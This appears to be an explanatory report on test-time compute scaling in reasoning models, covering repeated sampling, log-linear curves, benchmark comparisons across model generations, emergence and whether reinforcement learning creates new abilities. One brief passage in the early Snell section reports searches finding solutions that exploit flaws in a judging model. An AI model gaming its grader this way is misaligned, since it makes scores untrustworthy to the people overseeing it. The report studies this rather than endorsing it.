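Much of the research on this kind of search builds on two papers from the summer of 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1-preview. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models many attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automated tests, one open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts per problem, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On many tasks, each doubling of the number of attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once by a nearly constant amount.

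Without automated tests, most of this gain disappeared. With 10,000 attempts per maths problem instead of 100, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98.4% of problems at least once, up from 82.9%. But the researchers also had to choose one final answer per problem, by majority vote or with a reward model, a network that scores answers. Majority voting misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts, and even the selection method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

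Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, looked for better ways to use a fixed amount of compute on competition maths. They fine-tuned one version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers and another to judge each step of a solution. Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first answer was often nearly right, while a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked better on harder ones. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched or nearly matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

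They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. The small model with extra test-time compute often did better on easy and medium questions, especially if it would answer relatively few questions over its lifetime. On the hardest questions, the extra test-time compute barely helped, and the larger model was the better choice.

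Checking was a weak point here too. The revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the researchers had to choose among the versions by voting or with the judging model. On easy questions, a stronger search could lower accuracy because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the judge.

Snell and colleagues needed special fine-tuning because models in 2024 were poor at correcting themselves when simply asked to. Reinforcement learning has since made checking and revising part of a reasoning model's normal output.

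Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared serial and parallel scaling in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. They found that one longer attempt used tokens more efficiently than a majority vote over several parallel attempts, but the parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

The result for the hardest questions may not hold for every method or test. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), 15 to 20 times more compute raised accuracy on the hard questions in MMLU-Pro by 9.0 points, from 8.4%. Accuracy rose 8.5 points on medium questions but only 2.2 on easy ones, since the model already got 94.4% of the easy ones right. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), extra compute generally helps most when a model is competent at a task but hasn't mastered it, while a much weaker model mostly repeats its failures.

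### Why scores often rise in a straight line

Studies of test-time compute often plot scores against tokens on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor. The points often lie close to a straight line, which a simple model of a test can explain.

Suppose each task needs a certain number of tokens, and the model solves it whenever the budget is at least that large. The requirements run from 10,000 tokens to 100 million and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there are as many tasks between 10,000 and 100,000 as between 10 million and 100 million. For a budget of $B$ tokens within this range, the score is

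$$S(B)=\frac{\log_{10}(B/10{,}000)}{4}$$

The score is 25% at 100,000 tokens, 50% at 1 million and 75% at 10 million. Each doubling of the budget adds $\log_{10}(2)/4$, or about 7.5 percentage points.

On a line like this, going from 1 million tokens to 2 million takes an extra million tokens per task, while going from 50 million to 100 million takes an extra 50 million for the same 7.5-point gain. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that the logarithmic axis makes the gains look more impressive than they are, since compute has to grow exponentially for steady progress. The philosopher Toby Ord finds this pattern in data for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose score on hard maths problems rises in a straight line against the logarithm of its output tokens.

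Problems plausibly differ widely in how many tokens they need. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on problems they more often get wrong. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models had to find word sequences in long texts, and the reasoning needed rose steeply as the search became harder.

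Repeated attempts can also produce a smooth curve. The chance of solving any one problem rises quickly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one solution climbs from 23% after five attempts to 95% after 60. A whole test improves more gradually because its problems have very different success rates, and some need thousands of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this by examining 128 maths problems separately. They also proved that the shape of the overall curve at large numbers of attempts depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. The curve's slope therefore depends on the choice of problems as well as on the model.

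Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for using more tokens. A longer job takes more tokens even if nothing goes wrong. A model can also use more tokens on the same job to improve its chance of success, but the returns can diminish quickly. The article predicts that a model's costs will grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, until the model nears the limit of its ability and each further gain becomes much more expensive. The article's chart of this pattern uses invented data, but a later section covers measured curves for agents.

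### What would bend the line

The straight line depends on every task becoming solvable at some budget. A task stays out of reach if the model lacks a fact or skill it needs and can't look it up or work it out. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, a family of small open models, 10,000 attempts at each problem in a programming test, and the models solved none of the problems. If a fifth of the tasks in the example above were out of reach, each doubling would add 6 points instead of 7.5, and the score would never pass 80%. Snell and colleagues chose maths for their experiments because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge it needs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 papers which found that written reasoning helps mainly with maths and symbolic problems, and does little for questions of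 knowledge or common sense.

Errors can also build up over a long task. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake it never notices in every 10,000 tokens. It then finishes a million-token task correctly about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), and a 10-million-token task almost never. The line would bend sharply after the first million tokens, however large the budget. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had this problem on a much smaller scale. Its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with every operation added to a chain. Models that catch more of their own mistakes can go further before the line flattens. Long reasoning can also carry an early mistake forward, and a later section covers cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

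Imperfect checking also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct, and another 5% are wrong but pass the available tests. If the software requests new programs until one passes, half of the programs it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts it allows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models had more of these false passes on two coding benchmarks. Repeated attempts therefore couldn't bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When the researchers included a penalty for accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

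Scores can also level off because of how the test works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when extra compute raises scores only a little, the compute may not help, or the test may have given the model no good way to use it.

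## How much did each generation of reasoning models improve?

Leading models now score far higher than o1-preview did in September 2024. On an index that combines many tests, scores have risen more than twice as fast as they did before reasoning models. Part of the gain comes from letting models use more tokens on each task. But newer models often beat older ones with fewer tokens, so bigger budgets can't explain all of it. The exact split is hard to work out because many scores are published without a token count and some without an effort level.

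### The first evidence, from o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts o1's accuracy on AIME against the amount of reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used at test time. Accuracy rose steadily in both charts as compute increased on a logarithmic axis. The second chart is clearer evidence that thinking time matters because it isolates test-time compute from training compute. OpenAI put no token counts on either chart, so readers couldn't tell how much thinking a given score took.

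OpenAI also compared the new models with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. OpenAI ran o1 at the maximum compute setting but did not report the setting for o1-preview.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote over 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics questions | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology questions | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

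A vote over 64 attempts added only four points to GPT-4o's AIME score, so an ordinary model couldn't catch up just by trying more often. o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by less than 8 in biology, perhaps because the biology questions depend more on knowing facts.

Allowing more attempts can raise a model's score substantially. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

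In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested it at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 puzzles that were not public:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | about 335,000 | about 57 million |
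| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

GPT-4o had scored 5%. The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one and roughly halved the failure rate, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

The costs are estimates that ARC Prize has revised twice and now bases on the price of a later model, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

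The price of a given score soon fell. The Decoder reported that o4-mini, a small model released the same month as o3, got 21% on ARC-AGI-1 at about five cents a puzzle. The older o1-pro cost about $11 for a similar score.

### Progress on a single scale

Few tests can compare o1-preview with today's models, because the best models soon score near the maximum on most tests. To allow such comparisons, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them, not a percentage.

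| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
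| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The scores up to Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and most are uncertain by two or three points either way. The last two scores come from Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026. Later that month, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. The reasoning line starts in September 2024 nearly five points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. Extended to November 2026, the non-reasoning line reaches about 146, a level that o3 passed in April 2025. The reasoning line reaches 168 in the same month, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2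 is at the top of that range.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures. Progress sped up on three: the index itself, the time horizons measured by METR, an independent evaluator, and a combination of maths benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Progress showed no change of pace on the fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such a restricted set-up, but there was also only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

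The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence that reasoning caused the acceleration. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with progress rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. Developers also used more reinforcement learning and more compute at test time in the same period, among other changes. The three measures on which progress sped up lean towards maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

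The index also uses each model's best result across all effort settings, according to the news site Aigazine, so a company can raise its model's score by improving the model at existing effort levels or by adding a higher one.

### The latest models and their settings

Companies' launch results are more specific about effort, though they rarely include token counts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with its predecessor:

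| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, difficult coding tasks | 32.4% | 49.1% | xhigh for both |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, scientific research | 52.6% | 74.6% | Highest available |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | Highest available |
| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | Highest available for 5.1, high for 5.2 |
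| AA-Briefcase, office work | 61.5% | 66.1% | Highest available |

The Remote Labor Index result is the most informative, because Fable 5.2 more than doubled the older model's score without running at max effort. The FrontierCode comparison in the same set of results is less informative, because Anthropic lists Gemini 4 Carbon's score at medium effort next to rivals' scores at higher settings.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's recommended model for everyday work, but on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, it scored only about 2 points higher (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

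The highest effort level doesn't always give the best score. In a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic said the model did best on the Vending-Bench test at high effort, not max.

OpenAI's figures for its latest models do not include effort levels. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, at less than a third of the cost in both cases (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

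Safeguards also affect scores, because Fable models pass many biology and cybersecurity questions to a less capable Claude model. Whether a tester allows this can matter more than the effort level. When the testing company Vals AI let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%. Counting the refusals as failures lowered it to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

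### One model with thinking on and off

A comparison between generations mixes the effects of better training and more thinking. Running the same model with thinking on and off shows the effect of thinking alone.

In the Qwen3-8B experiments described earlier, turning thinking on more than tripled the model's AIME score. So in competition maths, thinking can make as much difference to a model's score as moving to a new generation.

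That comparison may overstate how much thinking adds, because turning thinking off can leave a model working in an unfamiliar way. With thinking off, the one-word cue that prompted Qwen3-8B to reason in its answer closed about two-thirds of the gap.

Some pairs of models come close to showing what reasoning training adds. DeepSeek built its ordinary model V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model and released them less than a month apart. In Epoch AI's data, R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1, a difference of about a year of progress at the pace of ordinary models. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scores 5.7 points more than the version without thinking. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores only one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, released a month earlier, and that difference is well within the uncertainty.

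In the same data, models also seem to have improved without extended thinking. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B scores 139.0, about three points more than o1-preview, a reasoning model from ten months earlier. But the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, and a model without a thinking mode can still write out steps in its answer.

Testers can't repeat the on/off comparison with the newest models. Fable 5's thinking is always on, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and GPT-6.2 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. The Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computation per answer, allow a looser comparison. GPT-5 Pro scores 0.3 points higher than GPT-5 on the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5. On the current trend, scores rise three points in about 11 weeks. So for models that already reason at length, adding more compute per answer seems to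 raise the index score much less than a year of other improvements does.

### More tokens, or better use of them?

The testing company Artificial Analysis counts the tokens that models use on its Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* has these figures for Fable 5.2 at max effort, next to the median for comparable models:

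| | Fable 5.2 at max | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 65 | 40 |
| Output tokens, whole index | 275 million | 72.8 million |
| Minutes per task | 44.1 | 12.9 |

Each task cost an average of $26.54. The top-scoring model was therefore also one of the heaviest users of tokens. But the median covers models in the same price range, including some that don't reason, so the gap doesn't show how token use has grown over time. Fable 5.2 also processed 28.3 billion input tokens during the test, about 100 for each token it wrote, probably because agents resend the conversation with every call.

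Comparing past scores doesn't show the growth either. On this index, Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 53 in September and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. The September drop almost certainly means Artificial Analysis changed the tests, since Anthropic's models were improving over the same months.

When testers compare two generations directly, the newer model often needs fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, both at max effort, and used fewer tokens. It still cost about 60% more, because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). That implies token use fell by about a third, if the mix of input and output stayed the same.

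GPT-6 Astra was also faster at using a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 at medium effort scored higher on FrontierCode than any other frontier model. This held whatever effort level the other models used, according to the system card as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). When all the models ran at xhigh effort, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5.2 at low effort came close to Fable 5.1 at higher effort.

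The low cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's results also suggests that the model used fewer tokens. OpenAI cut its prices by 20% for ordinary input and output, and by 60% for cached input, which is text the system has already processed. Even if the whole bill had been for cached input, the price cut alone would have left 40% of the old cost. The actual cost was less than a third of the old one, so the model must have used fewer tokens.

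At the top effort level, though, token use may still be growing. Simon Willison, a programmer, asks each new model to write code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, and records the cost. Dividing the cost by the price of output gives a rough token count:

| Effort level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| high | 18.37¢, about 3,700 tokens | 11.55¢, about 2,900 tokens |
| xhigh | 33.85¢, about 6,800 tokens | 17.70¢, about 4,400 tokens |
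| max | 63.21¢, about 12,600 tokens | 88.71¢, about 22,200 tokens |

The newer model used fewer tokens at the high and xhigh settings but about 75% more at max. With only one picture per setting, some of this could be chance. Still, it shows how a company could truthfully say that a new model needs fewer tokens, even though it uses more than the old one at the highest setting. If a tester compares the two models only at max, the newer one has the advantage of a bigger token budget as well as being a better model.

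Gains also shrink as models think longer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each reasoning model at several thinking levels, and the curves typically flatten as thinking time increases. A later section covers the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of model generations on long tasks at several token budgets.

### When a score jumps suddenly

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was two months older and had scored 7.8%. People often call a jump like this emergence, meaning that an ability seems absent in weaker models and then suddenly appears in a stronger one. Researchers disagree about whether the ability itself appears suddenly or only the score jumps.

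A steady improvement in accuracy per step can produce a sudden rise in scores when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent has to complete 500 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes occur independently. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{500}$. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises its success rate from about 0.7% to about 61%.

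Now suppose that each new generation makes half as many mistakes as the one before:

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.875% | 54% |
| 5 | 99.9375% | 73% |

The rate of mistakes fell by the same factor with each generation, but two valid ways of measuring that improvement would give very different impressions. A tester who counted only completed tasks would see the first generation finish almost none and the fourth finish enough to be useful, while one who graded every step would see accuracy rise by less than one percentage point.

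Sceptics of emergence take examples like this to mean that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would have given some warning. But people who use these models need finished tasks, and a model that finishes 61% of them can do work that one finishing 0.7% can't. A finer measure may also be hard to find in advance, since many tasks don't divide neatly into steps that a tester can grade.

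The calculation also doesn't show why accuracy per step improved. An agent that still makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of them, has a 0.1% error rate and completes 61% of its tasks. The jump would then have come from a new skill, checking its own work.

Compounding doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result well. Under the same assumptions, a rise from 7.8% to 99.9% would need the error rate per step to fall by a factor of about 2,500, however many steps the games take. Between the same two models, the failure rate on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell by a factor of only seven. It seems more likely that GPT-6 Astra gained something that helps with nearly all of these games, such as a reliable way of exploring an unfamiliar one. That could have come from its training, a larger budget or changes to the software that ran it, and we can't tell which from the two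 scores alone.

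## Did reasoning training create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

In the small open models that researchers can test, reinforcement learning has mostly brought out existing abilities. It makes a model much more likely to solve problems it could already solve occasionally. It can also add new abilities, and the best evidence comes from models that learn to combine skills they already have.

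The usual test compares a trained model with its base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. Suppose the trained model solves a problem on most attempts and the base model solves it on one attempt in 200. In 1,000 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once, so training may only have made an available solution more likely, which researchers call sharpening. If each model tried only once, training would seem to have taught something new.

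No number of failed attempts can prove that a base model lacks an ability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so it could in principle write any solution. The practical question is whether the model is likely to produce a correct solution in a realistic number of attempts.

### Base models catch up over many attempts

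Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. They used six tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and allowed between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

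The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but they also fell behind as attempts increased. Tests of coding and of maths problems with images showed the same pattern.

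The trained models also mostly solved the same problems as their base models. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved those same 19 and 4 others.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages, both on its training problems and on new ones of the same kind:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
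|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 kept falling on both. The later training therefore helped little on new problems and made some rare solutions harder to find.

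The base model didn't score higher on every benchmark. On MATH-500, models trained with each of six methods scored slightly higher than their base at 256 attempts, though every score was above 96%, so there was little room for a difference.

### What the two scores mean in practice

Here is a simplified version of the same pattern, in which pass@1 rises from 10% to 40% while pass@256 falls. The test has 100 problems of three kinds:

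| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt on 60 problems | 16% | 67% |
| Success rate per attempt on 20 harder problems | 2% | 0% |
| Success rate per attempt on the last 20 problems | 0% | 0% |
| Pass@1 for the whole test | 10% | 40% |
| Pass@256 for the whole test | 80% | 60% |

For a user who asks once and can't check the answer, pass@1 matters most, and the trained model is right four times as often as the base model. A programmer with reliable automated tests can let the model keep trying until a program passes. Even then, the trained model solves more problems if each gets 14 attempts or fewer. With 15 or more, the base model does better, because it sometimes solves the 20 harder problems that the trained model can no longer solve.

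A risk assessor needs both figures. Suppose each problem is a way of breaking into a computer system. An attacker can see whether an attempt worked and may need only one success, so the base model's pass@1 of 10% would badly understate what a patient attacker could do. Its pass@256 of 80% is a better guide. The trained model's lower pass@256 is little reassurance if the attacker can also download the base model.

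The rise in pass@1 matters for attackers who get only one try and for longer jobs, where gains in reliability compound. If a job requires solving five of the 60 easier problems in a row, with no retries, the chance of success rises from about 0.01% to 13%.

### Does longer training find new solutions?

Rare solutions can disappear because training seldom rewards them. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, there is an 85% chance that all the answers in a batch of 16 will be wrong, and the model then learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that training on other problems meanwhile makes the model's answers less varied, which can remove the rare solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems it rarely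 solves.

Another possibility is that the training runs were too short and covered too few subjects. *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning) suggests this after reporting new reasoning patterns in its own model. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training such a model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for about 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the answers varied, NVIDIA sampled tokens with more randomness and limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy, which was updated from time to time. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, partly because the model learned to put its answers between the right tags.

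Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question on most tests. They compared the second version with its starting model on 3,404 questions:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it at least once | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

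The ProRL model found solutions that its starting model never produced, mostly outside maths, but it no longer found more than three times as many that the starting model had produced. Chance explains some of these changes, since a model that solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of missing it in any set of 1,024. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

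Whether the ProRL model beat its starting model when both had many attempts depended on the task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised accuracy from 12% to 96% with one attempt, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the ProRL model still scored higher at the largest number of attempts tested. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first ProRL version.

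ProRL's starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so these results show what extra reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model. Imitation seems better than reinforcement learning at adding solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems with each method. At 256 attempts, imitation matched or improved the base model's score on all six tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four.

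Studies from 2026 suggest that whether reasoning training creates new abilities depends on how it is done. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made solvable some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains as training went on. Restricting the updates to the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it started directly from a pretrained model, but only sharpened a model that had already been trained to imitate solutions to the same questions.

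Another study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), examined the internal representations of models doing arithmetic. It concluded that training changed which outputs were likely but didn't reshape how the models represented reasoning errors.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Base models may also look better than they are at large k, because a model can reach the right answer by luck. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

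In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had tested, and had a small reasoning model check each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model now stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

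Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked some solutions by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems among the hardest it solved on GSM8K, and for five of six on AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case. They also found the same crossover in coding, where lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

Lucky answers probably inflate base models' AIME scores, but they don't explain the whole pattern. The evidence on each side is limited. Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems by hand. Wen and colleagues tested only one pair of models and relied on an AI judge that makes mistakes.

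### Combining known skills

A model could also learn something new by combining old skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using rules for changing strings of text. They found that models that could already apply each rule separately could learn, through reinforcement learning, to apply one rule to the result of another. They count this as a new skill.

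Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They replaced numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't simply rely on arithmetic it already knew. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated solutions that worked forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or a mixture of both. The researchers then trained it on longer problems:

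| Solutions the model had imitated | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods learned which one suited each problem, but no model invented the method missing from its examples. Chains of problems gave a similar result. Reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five parts if it had first imitated solutions to two-part chains. The same training didn't help a model that had seen only single problems, possibly because it solved too few chains at the start to give the training anything to reward.

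Developers would like models to combine skills without special training, because small tasks that need only one skill may be easier to check. *OMEGA* (2025) found that in maths, models that had mastered two skills separately usually couldn't solve problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

Including combined problems in the training seems to work better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems were much more accurate on chains of three linked problems than models trained only on single problems. Accuracy was 69.4% instead of 40.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78.4% instead of 58.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned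 to build kinds of expressions that were not in their training, although some shapes of expression remained difficult.

Some of the clearest evidence for new abilities comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. The researchers trained a small model only on artificial rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew what it had seen before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve new problems that the earlier version rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

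### Skipping the thinking

If training helps a model mainly by making good solutions more likely, the model might find many of them without long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They started each response with a thinking block that contained only a sentence saying the thinking was finished. The model then went straight to a solution, which still included some written steps.

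Ma and colleagues then gave both versions the same token budget and forced a final answer when it ran out. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a maths competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. With around 3,500 tokens, the model scored higher with thinking on a single attempt, but higher without it when given two or more attempts. The exception was the coding test LiveCodeBench, where skipping thinking saved few tokens and the model scored higher with thinking on one attempt even at low budgets.

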